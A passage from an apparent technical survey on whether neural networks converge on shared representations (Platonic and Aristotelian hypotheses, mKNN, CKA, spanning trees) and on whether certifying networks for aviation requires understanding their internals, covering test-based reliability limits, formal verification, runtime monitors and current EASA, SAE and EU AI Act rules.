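The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Similarity on one collection therefore predicts a little over half of the variation in similarity on another. The order of the scores carried over better than their values, and pairs of models with moderate similarity varied most. CKA with an RBF kernel and a rank correlation of distances gave similar average scores, so the result doesn't depend on linear CKA alone.

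Width may account for some of the consistency. Two wide models have a higher null baseline than two narrow ones on every collection, which would make the lists agree even if the models had nothing else in common. With 10,000 images and about 1,000 neurons, the baseline is at most 0.09. The effect is therefore probably small for large collections, but it could matter for small ones.

Measurements of how similar two models are agreed most between datasets of similar kinds. Those made on aircraft photographs and medical images agreed poorly with those made on almost all other datasets. A comparison on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to how similar two models are on tissue samples, which matters if someone wants to use evidence about one model to support claims about another in a hospital.

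Ciernik and colleagues grouped models by training objective, architecture, training data and size, and found that the training objective had the most effect on how consistent the similarities between models were across datasets. Self-supervised models, which learn without labels, had the most consistent similarities. The least consistent were those between models trained on labels and models trained to match images with captions. Architecture had little effect. In plots of the similarities, models formed obvious groups by training objective but not by architecture.

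Ciernik and colleagues attribute the greater consistency of self-supervised models to training without labels or captions, which tie a model's features to certain categories that don't carry over to images of other things. But the training objective is partly confounded with the training data. For example, only models trained on captions had learned from the very largest collections, and all the models trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, had learned from labels. Ciernik and colleagues also suggest that self-supervised models may look more consistent because researchers usually read them at a layer further from the final task.

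The study also tested whether models with similar representations perform similarly. They did on datasets that cover a single kind of object, such as flowers. Pairs with low CKA tended to differ widely in accuracy, and no two highly accurate models had very different representations. On ImageNet the relation was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. Models may be able to classify photographs with varied subjects and backgrounds correctly in several ways, but may need particular details to tell one flower from another.

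## Whether capable networks converge on one representation

If separately trained text encoders share enough geometry for vec2vec to translate between them without paired examples, perhaps all capable networks are approaching the same representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and on different modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the events that produce them correspond to the real things.

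The hypothesis is that representations become more alike as networks become more capable, and that this happens because the representations reflect the world. Similarity scores can directly test only the first claim.

### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well across many tasks than across a few, so training on more tasks and data leaves fewer solutions. Larger networks can represent more functions, so if a best solution exists, they are more likely to come close to it. Training also favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks. This should stop a network with spare capacity from learning an overly complicated solution.

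They also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. Every event in it has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. With enough data and capacity, its best representation f satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c,

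where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. If two events each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.04, the logarithm is log 4, or 1.39. Their pictures occur together exactly as often as their captions do. A network that has seen only pictures and one that has seen only captions therefore arrive at the same dot products, up to a constant, and so at the same distances between events.

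The argument fails if the match is not one to one. For example, if pictures of robins and crows both have the caption "a bird", the network trained on captions has one point where the network trained on pictures has two.

### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models by how many nearest neighbours they shared (mKNN) on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of the 19 classification tasks tested were more similar to one another. However, 49 of the 78 were small networks trained on many different image collections, some of them synthetic. Most of these were probably among the weaker models, so part of the variety among weak models probably came from their training data.

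The more striking test compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. The score for each pair of models was the highest mKNN, with k = 10, across all pairs of their layers. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours agreed with those of the vision models.

The agreement was still slight, with scores reaching only about 0.16 out of 1. Even the best pairs shared fewer than two of ten neighbours on average. That score is well above the chance level of 0.01, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between it and 1 is noise or a major difference. They also report switching to mKNN after CKA showed only a very weak trend.

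Their other caveats concern how far the hypothesis extends. They suggest that the information two modalities share may limit how similar their representations can be, since no picture fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech" and no description fully conveys a solar eclipse. They found that more detailed captions raised the similarity scores. They saw less convergence in robotics, and they expect that systems built for one narrow purpose may not converge at all. Some of the similarity may also come from researchers' preference for human-like systems and from the hardware they share.

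### Neighbours without distances

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models with scores calibrated by shuffling. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 image-text pairs, and used the highest-scoring pair of layers for each of the 204 model pairs. Some layers had up to eight times as many neurons as there were inputs, which can give CKA a high score even when the representations are unrelated.

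| Measure | Correlation with language-model capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They concluded that networks' representations converge in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart inputs are. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends on distances between close inputs, supported this conclusion because it showed no alignment after calibration.

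They call their weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If all distances between inputs are the same in two networks, each input must also have the same nearest neighbours in both, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but not the reverse.

Five inputs are enough to show why. Each layer below has a single neuron, so each input is a point on a line.

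| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 24 |
| Layer B | 0 | 1 | 21 | 22 | 24 |
| Layer C | 1 | 0 | 21 | 22 | 24 |

In both A and B, inputs 1 and 2 are each other's nearest neighbours, as are inputs 3 and 4, and input 5 is closest to input 4. mKNN with k = 1 is therefore 1. But inputs 2 and 3 are 2 apart in A and 20 apart in B, while inputs 4 and 5 are 20 apart in A and 2 apart in B. The correlation between the two lists of ten distances is 0.06. Linear CKA is 0.37, not far above the 0.25 that shuffling the inputs would give on average.

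### Spanning trees

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that mKNN and CKA differ in two ways. mKNN is local and depends only on which inputs are nearest neighbors, while CKA covers all the inputs and also depends on how similar they are numerically. The difference in their results could therefore come from the scale of the comparison or from the kind of relation compared.

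To separate the two, they needed a global measure of who is linked to whom, and they chose the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. To build it, link the closest pair, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair that earlier links already connect. A tree on n inputs has n − 1 links. With T_X and T_Y as the sets of links in two layers, the overlap is

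|T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1).

In the example, the trees of A and B have the same links (1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5), so their overlap is 1 even though the distances differ. Layer C swaps inputs 1 and 2. It has the same nearest neighbours as B, but its tree joins the two groups through 1–3 instead of 2–3, so its overlap with B is 3/4.

The two-by-two design adds a version of each measure that also compares lengths:

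| | Which inputs are linked | Links and their lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Local | mKNN | mKNN, weighted by agreement in length |
| Global | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap, weighted in the same way |

A link found in both layers counts as exp(−|log a − log b|/τ) instead of 1, where a and b are its lengths in the two layers, each divided by a typical large distance in that layer. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If a link is twice as long in one layer as in the other after this scaling, it counts as 0.5 when τ is 1 and as 0.001 when τ is 0.1.

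You et al. applied the four measures to the same 204 model pairs, with calibration. The table shows how much of each score remained as the test became stricter. It also shows the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its alignment with vision models.

| Test | Local score kept | Global score kept | Correlation with size, local | Correlation with size, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
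| Links only | 100% | 100% | 0.913 | 0.770 |
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 0.376 | 0.388 |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.269 | 0.353 |
| τ = 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.293 | 0.128 |

A smaller τ necessarily lowers the scores, because it reduces the weight of every imperfect match. The weaker correlation with model size is more informative, since shrinking all the scores equally would leave it unchanged. The correlation is a rough estimate because each language-model family has only three to five members, but the decline was statistically significant at both scales. You et al. conclude that links converge both locally and globally, while distances agree much less at either scale. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models.

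### How global is a spanning tree?

Across the 204 pairs, the rank correlation between mKNN and spanning-tree overlap was 0.968. You and colleagues take this as a sign that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, offer another explanation. When all distances differ, a spanning tree must contain the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, because no shorter link could connect that input to the rest. Three of the four links in layer A's tree, all except 2–3, are of this kind. In the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues studied, such links made up about 88 per cent of those the trees shared. The remaining shared links were more numerous than chance would produce, but had no established trend with model size. The case for global convergence of links is therefore much weaker than the tree scores suggest.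 The finding about distances still stands, because it also holds for mKNN alone.

Shi and colleagues also question the evidence against global convergence. For CKA, the layers with the highest effective dimensionality largely determine the calibration threshold, even if the highest score comes from other layers. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.50 and its threshold is 0.20, which gives a calibrated score of 0.30/0.80 = 0.38. A larger model's best score is 0.60, but one very high-dimensional layer raises its threshold to 0.45. Its calibrated score is 0.15/0.55 = 0.27, which is lower than the small model's even though its score before calibration was higher.

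Something similar happened with the first LLaMA family of language models, where calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, halfway through the models or at the end, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend. The fall from 0.86 to 0.45 therefore can't rule out that distances converge, though this doesn't establish that they do. A fairer test would fix the layers in advance or use debiased CKA.

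### Larger samples and richer captions

The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the closest 1 per cent, which may not be very close. In a small collection, a picture of a car and its caption may have the same nearest neighbour only because the collection contains one other car. With millions of examples, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model.

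Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by searching for neighbours in ever larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, mKNN with k = 10 fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. It stayed stable when k was always 1 per cent of the collection. On a million pairs, stronger language models no longer agreed more with vision at k = 10, but they still did at 1 per cent.

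Shi and colleagues point out that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection lie closer to the input. Koepke and colleagues would accept that, since they wanted a finer test. Their best evidence is a control in which pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. Models from the same modality can therefore share fine structure, but vision and language models mostly don't share it with each other. The agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local covers fairly broad neighbourhoods.

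Poor captions explain some of the gap. On ImageNet photographs, longer captions increased agreement, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. The rank correlation of distances between vision and language models then reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the level between vision models, compared with 83 to 92 per cent for CKA. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the modalities share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. The enlarged collections support this conclusion better than their breakdown of the distances does. In that breakdown, agreement within classes was 77 to 85 per cent of the level between vision models, and agreement between class averages was about 84 per cent of that level (0.79 against 0.94).

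Real data also rarely pair one image with one caption. mKNN fell when Koepke and colleagues added up to 11 captions per image, or 12 images per caption. They attribute this to a fault in the measure, because a version that grouped the copies and adjusted the number of neighbours remained stable. Comparisons of text with video and audio followed the same pattern as text with images, with agreement falling when k was fixed and holding steady when k was set at 1 per cent. For stronger language models, agreement was slightly higher with video but no higher with audio.

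The trend with capability is also less certain for newer models. Koepke and colleagues found that among 55 language models it partly continued when they measured capability by text prediction or common-sense completion, but levelled off when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are informative enough. Both studies find that agreement between vision and language is far lower than agreement within one modality.

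### What similarity says about reality

Even strong agreement between networks would not establish the second half of the hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across modalities but calls the further step unmotivated, arguing that representations can't converge on the probability distribution over events because that distribution is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an older problem from the philosophy of mind. If an internal state occurs both for horses and for cows seen at dusk, correlation alone can't settle whether it represents only horses or horses and some cows. If two networks had this same state, their representations would match perfectly, but the match wouldn't show what the state represents. The representations could also match because the networks' data contain the same misleading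 correlation.

### When convergence must occur or fail

The mathematical results so far concern simplified networks, and they conflict on what training does. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) study deep linear networks, which have many layers but no activation functions. They prove that two such networks trained with stochastic gradient descent learn the same representation, up to a rotation, in every pair of layers, even if their widths, depths and training data differ. Most of the solutions with the lowest error don't have this property, but stochastic gradient descent selects ones that do. The proof also suggests at least six ways convergence can fail. One obstacle is weight decay, which favours small weights. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which contains the original theorem, shows that weight decay leads to representations that are not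 universal.

In the linear autoencoder that Shi and colleagues analyse, weight decay has the opposite effect. They assume training in infinitely small steps, without the random fluctuations of stochastic gradient descent. Without weight decay, each run keeps a trace of its starting weights, and two runs almost surely have a CKA below 1 however much data they receive. Weight decay removes the trace and makes the distances agree. The results are compatible because they concern different networks and different idealisations of training. Together they show that good performance and plentiful data don't guarantee convergence.

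A second theorem from Shi and colleagues explains how neighbours could agree when distances don't. Two contrastive learners with different objectives study the same data, in a simplified setting with finitely many possible inputs. As the data grow, a squared distance of D in one becomes

2(1 − exp(−D/2t))

in the other, where t is a constant called the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. Larger distances shrink more, but their order never changes, so the two networks have identical neighbours and spanning trees and a CKA below 1. Experiments confirmed the main predictions in the simplified models. Trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions contradicted several of them.

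### Shared errors

Convergence matters in practice when people use one model to check another. Suppose two models each get 1 question in 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, both get the same question wrong 1 time in 10,000. If half of each model's errors are on the same questions, this happens at least 1 time in 200, or 50 times as often.

Huh and colleagues suggest that if models converge on an accurate picture of reality, larger models should make fewer false statements and amplify biases less, provided their training data are diverse and complete enough. They expect larger models to still have biases, but ones that match those in the data more closely. On that view, errors that come from the data are the most likely to remain, and models trained on much the same text would share them.

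Two language models may have similar representations even though scores between vision and language models are low. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models from different families ordered the captions within each ImageNet class almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. A second language model may therefore be a less independent check than we would expect, even if it comes from a different developer.

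Still, no similarity score can show how often two models make the same mistakes. Braun and colleagues' linear networks could give different answers even with identical hidden layers. The networks that Morcos and colleagues trained on random labels had dissimilar later layers but gave the same wrong answers on their training images. Researchers can only measure shared mistakes by running both models on questions with known answers and counting them.

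## The argument that certification requires understanding internals

Before an aircraft, car or medical device goes into use, an authority or independent assessor usually has to certify that it meets stated safety requirements. Aviation has some of the most detailed rules for software. Engineers first ask how bad the effects of a failure could be, and the answer determines how much evidence they must supply. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, they then do the following:

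1. Derive requirements for the software from those for the aircraft.
2. Break these down until they are detailed enough to write code from.
3. Write the code, and record which requirement each part serves.
4. Test every requirement, and check which parts of the code the tests ran. If a part never ran, either a test is missing or the code does something nobody asked for.

Records that link requirements to code, and back, provide traceability. For example, the requirement "warn the crew if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up" becomes a line of code that checks two conditions, and a reviewer can compare that line with the requirement.

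### Why learned weights break traceability

Suppose a network learns to find runways in camera images. Its requirements may set a minimum detection rate in rain, but no particular weight implements that requirement. A reviewer who sees that one weight is 0.083 can't tell which requirement it serves, or whether 0.084 would be wrong. Engineers can trace the training program to requirements, but that program would run the same way on bad data. Checking for code that never ran doesn't help either, because processing a single image executes almost every line of the network's code.

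*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, which found that for machine learning "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". The paper takes this to mean that a network may not give the same output for the same input, but a network with fixed weights normally does. The uncertainty is about whether training on examples has produced weights that meet the requirements.

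*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing standards to this change from requirements to data as the basis of development. In 2021, the standards body SAE International published a list of such shortcomings, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, as a first step towards a new standard.

### The four premises

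If reviewers can't trace the weights to requirements, they could instead examine what training produced. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares this to inspecting a structure, since it could show why a model behaves as it does as well as how well it did on past tests. The argument that certification requires such an inspection has four premises:

1. Testing can't establish the very low failure rates that safety-critical functions need.
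2. Test inputs differ from the conditions of use, and networks that agree on the tests can differ elsewhere.
3. A network's internal mechanism determines what it does on untested inputs.
4. People can identify that mechanism well enough to bound the network's behaviour.

Even if all four are true, they show only that understanding the internals is one way to justify a certificate. To show that it is necessary, we would also have to rule out the alternatives.

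### Testing for very low failure rates

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, the test must be so long that a system with that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ.

The table applies this to the failure rates that aviation authorities accept for large aeroplanes.

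| Worst effect of a failure | Highest accepted rate per flight hour | Test hours needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years for one system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running day and night. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

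In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated that if a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, 10,000 copies would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure. Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement would also take too long. For one program, their model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

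Faster testing helps only in special cases. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 1.32 years of testing. At ten inputs a second, which is about the slowest rate for a digital flight control system, it gives 1.14 million years.

The problem is similar for self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, found that showing reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. With the American rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the formula above gives 275 million miles without a death to show that a vehicle is no worse than human drivers. They conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence.

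One objection is that many functions don't need such low rates. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. This is compatible with Littlewood's finding, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the levels we can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest". The table is consistent with both, since 3,000 hours of testing is easy to arrange.

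Another objection is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, includes a reply to Kalra and Paddock about how much driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a system has no dangerous fault, and think that a faulty one would fail once in a million hours. After 3 million hours without a failure, the probability of a fault drops from 10 per cent to 0.55 per cent. But if a faulty system would fail only once in 100 million hours, the same test lowers the probability only to 9.7 per cent. Even so, according to the reply, strong claims remain hard to prove, and the result depends heavily on the earlier confidence. For ordinary software, much of that confidence comes from traceability, so a network needs another source.

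The premise therefore holds for the most dangerous failures, but it isn't specific to networks. Butler and Finelli wrote about conventional software, which authorities certify anyway, based on how engineers developed it. They also argued that modelling a program's internal structure doesn't make its failure rate measurable. Their result shows that testing isn't enough, but it doesn't show that interpretation would provide the missing evidence.

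### Conditions that the tests miss

The calculation above also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers design it for. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to show that their test data cover the whole ODD, including edge cases. It also asks them to test inputs from outside the ODD and inputs chosen to cause errors.

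Full coverage quickly becomes impossible as the number of conditions grows. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach EASA suggests, which is to divide the space of conditions into small cells and check each one. With ten conditions, such as visibility and the height of the sun, and ten ranges for each, there are 10 billion cells.

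EASA's concept paper suggests testing a model's performance on every pair of conditions instead. That leaves 45 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 4,500 in all, which a few hundred well-chosen tests can cover. A failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, a wet runway and a dirty lens, could still go undetected.

Networks that agree on one set of inputs can also disagree on others. For example, the networks that Morcos and colleagues trained on random labels disagreed on new images. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, a network that recognises shapes and one that recognises colours would both pass any test in which each digit always has the same colour.

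Better test data, such as images with the colours switched, could distinguish the two networks, but engineers would have to suspect first that colour matters. A list of test conditions drawn up in advance may omit the one that matters. EASA (2026), in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, also points out that systems may be sensitive to changes in data quality or operating context, so even tests that closely match the conditions of use may not keep matching them.

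### From mechanism to behaviour

In one sense, the mechanism obviously determines behaviour on untested inputs, because the weights and the input together fix the output, apart from small differences between computers. But reviewers can't read millions of weights, so they need a shorter description, such as "this network recognises digits by colour". The premise is useful only if such a description also holds for untested inputs.

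The argument that certification requires understanding internals is strongest when inspecting a network reveals a missing test. For example, if inspection shows that a network relies on colour to classify digits, we can predict, before testing it, that it will misclassify a digit in the wrong colour.

Most descriptions of a network's internals, including neuron labels and ablation results, come from observing the network on particular inputs. Like tests, they therefore can't guarantee how the network will behave on other inputs, although they may support a better guess.

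Some facts about a network's weights hold for every input. For example, a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can't affect the output. An argument that used only such facts would avoid the problem of untested inputs, but researchers rarely describe large networks this way.

Many accidents also have causes outside the network, such as a failed sensor or a pilot who trusts a wrong answer, and understanding the layers doesn't help with those.

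### Understanding that gives a bound

A bound is a claim about every input in some set, for example that a network never recommends a descent when another aircraft is directly below. An explanation that is right for most inputs doesn't establish a bound.

Suppose researchers split a layer's activation into a part they understand and a remainder e, and the next step multiplies the activation by weights w. Leaving out the remainder then changes the result by at most

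‖e‖ · ‖w‖.

Guaranteeing the result requires knowing the largest value the remainder e can take on any allowed input. Evaluations of sparse autoencoders and similar methods instead measure its average size over a collection of inputs. An explanation could account for 99 per cent of a layer's variance and still miss a feature that appears once in a billion hours of flight.

This is the most doubtful of the four premises, since researchers have so far turned interpretations into proofs only for very small models. *Explainable AI* also mentions the more basic objection that a perfect model wouldn't need to be understood because it would never fail. This is true, but an authority has to know that the model never fails, and testing can't show that.

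### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against explaining complex models after training. An explanation that agrees with the model nine times out of ten is wrong the rest of the time, and nobody knows in which cases. If it always agreed, it could replace the model. She recommends models that are simple enough to check directly, such as a short list of rules. Her main example uses people's age, sex and number of past offences to predict whether they will commit another crime, and it is about as accurate as a secret commercial system.

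Rudin argues that when inputs are meaningful quantities, simple models often do as well as complex ones, which makes her proposal attractive for a system that monitors engine temperature and pressure, for example. It is harder to apply to camera images, where a single pixel means little. For images, Rudin points to networks that classify by comparing parts of an image with stored examples. Such a network can show which example it matched, but learned layers still determine what counts as similar, so part of the problem of interpreting those layers remains.

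### Proofs without interpretation

Formal verification tries to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a region. The ReLU layer R from the running example shows how this works. Its neurons output ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁), where x₁ is the first number of the input, and an input counts as a dog if the two outputs add up to more than 0.5.

We can prove that the network classifies every input with x₁ between 0.8 and 1.2 as a dog. The first neuron's output must lie between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second's must be 0, so the sum is at least 0.8. The proof covers infinitely many inputs and doesn't require knowing what either neuron represents.

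Suppose we want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5 when x₁ is between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, but this only proves that the sum is at most 2. To get a tighter bound, we split the problem into two cases. If x₁ is positive, the second neuron outputs 0, and if x₁ is negative, the first one does. The sum is therefore at most 1. The number of cases can double with each added neuron, so 300 neurons could require about 10^90 cases. Practical solvers avoid most of them by splitting only where they have to.

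Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced such a solver in *Reluplex* (2017). According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), it was the first solver of its type designed for deep networks. They tested it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. They checked ten properties, including that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit. The solver proved many of the properties, but for others it either found inputs that violated them or ran out of time.

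Verification tools have improved a lot since then. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared them every year since 2020, and its benchmarks have included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. For networks of this size, tools usually check that small changes to the pixels of one image don't change the answer. EASA's concept paper calls formal methods promising but says they seem "limited to local evaluations". The ACAS Xu properties cover much wider regions of the input space, which is easier with five inputs than with thousands of pixels.

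The other limit is that engineers can't always express the property as a formula. They can write one for "far away and much slower", but nobody can write one that is true of exactly those images that contain a runway. Interpretation doesn't obviously solve this, because a feature that responds to runways is also learned and may be wrong.

Formal verification can prove bounds on a network's behavior without requiring anyone to understand its internals. It gives guarantees for small networks with measurable inputs, but much narrower ones for large image networks.

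### Monitors and fallbacks

Engineers can also accept that a network will sometimes be wrong and build a system that stays safe when it is. A monitor checks the network's inputs and outputs, and a simpler fallback takes over if something looks wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* presents this protection as a way to certify networks. In its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to monitor whether inputs are within the ODD, whether outputs are within performance limits, and how confident the system is.

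Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor misses 1 error in 100,000. If the monitor's misses are independent of the cause of the error, a dangerous error gets through once in a billion hours. But suppose a tenth of the errors happen in fog, where the monitor misses 1 in 100. Then it misses at least 1 error in 1,000 overall, and one gets through about every 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli raised the same difficulty about separately written programs that check one another, since no practical experiment can show that they fail independently at very low rates.

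A simple rule avoids relying on independence. Ordinary code can stop a system from banking an aircraft by more than 30 degrees, whatever the network outputs, and engineers can trace that code to a requirement. But this limit can't detect an approach to the wrong runway at a normal bank angle. The fallback must also be safe to use at any moment, which is easier to achieve for a car, which can stop, than for an aircraft in the air.

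### Statistical evidence, as in medicine

Regulators approve drugs mainly on clinical trials, even if nobody knows how the drugs work. People took aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane explained its main mechanism in 1971. If a network and a drug had done equally well in trials, it would be odd to demand more understanding of the network.

The main difference between approving drugs and certifying aircraft is the failure rate that people accept. If no patient in a trial of 3,000 has a particular side effect, we can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. That rate can be acceptable for a drug that treats a serious illness, and doctors continue to report side effects after approval. People would not accept an aircraft that failed catastrophically once in 1,000 flight hours.

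The comparison is therefore reasonable for functions whose failure does limited harm. It also fits the principle in EASA's 2026 paper that evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system.

### What rules and standards require

None of the main rules and standards for aviation, road vehicles and general AI requires an account of what a network's internal layers represent. EASA's guidance comes closest. In 2021, according to Aviation Today, it referred to opening the "AI black box" as far as practicable. Under the 2024 concept paper, applicants identify who needs explanations and why, and one of the goals is the absence of unintended behaviour. They must then document suitable methods "at AI/ML item and/or output level", meaning explanations of the whole model, single outputs or both.

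The methods EASA mentions include pictures of a network's filters and the inputs that activate its neurons most. These are only examples, and an applicant can choose methods that explain outputs alone. EASA also reverses the order of the four-premise argument by treating confidence in a model's performance as a condition for useful explanations. It accepts, however, that this process may not make the inner design of a neural network clear enough.

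EASA released a proposed third issue of its guidance in June 2026, adding reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present. A separate proposal for formal rules, published in November 2025, covers AI that assists people or works with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and a second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In the summary of its approach, EASA asks for enough information to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, at a level that suits the context.

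Certification projects have begun before the rules are final. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions several under special conditions, including an AI system for detecting other aircraft that EASA's programme manager thought might be certified early in 2026.

SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE first aimed to publish the standard by the end of 2025, but it has fallen behind schedule. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication date of June 2026, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives December 2026.

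The draft does require a detailed record of a network's internals. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) explains that this record, the ML Model Description, lists every operation in the model and how data flow between them. The record is meant to ensure that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one that engineers trained and tested. A complete description could therefore include every step of a layer's computation without saying what the layer detects.

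For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends existing safety standards to AI. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, design errors or hardware faults in AI components, and calls for a reasoned safety case supported by evidence. Interpreting the network could contribute to that case, but so could tests, data checks and monitors.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their outputs. Their documentation must describe their general logic and main design choices. A developer can meet these requirements without explaining individual layers.

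The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in regulated products. Aviation follows a separate route. Article 108 of the Act requires the EU to take these requirements into account in its aviation rules, and EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to them.

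## How far present methods can support a certificate

The argument that certification requires understanding a network's internals depends most on its last premise, that people can understand a network well enough to bound its behaviour. The best evidence for this premise comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), although the networks studied were tiny.

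### From an explanation to a proof

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the input, and no other processing block. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

A proof in this setting has two parts: a program that computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any weights. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program does. A program that always returns 0 gives a valid but useless bound. Running the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs gives the exact accuracy, but this becomes impossible for longer lists.

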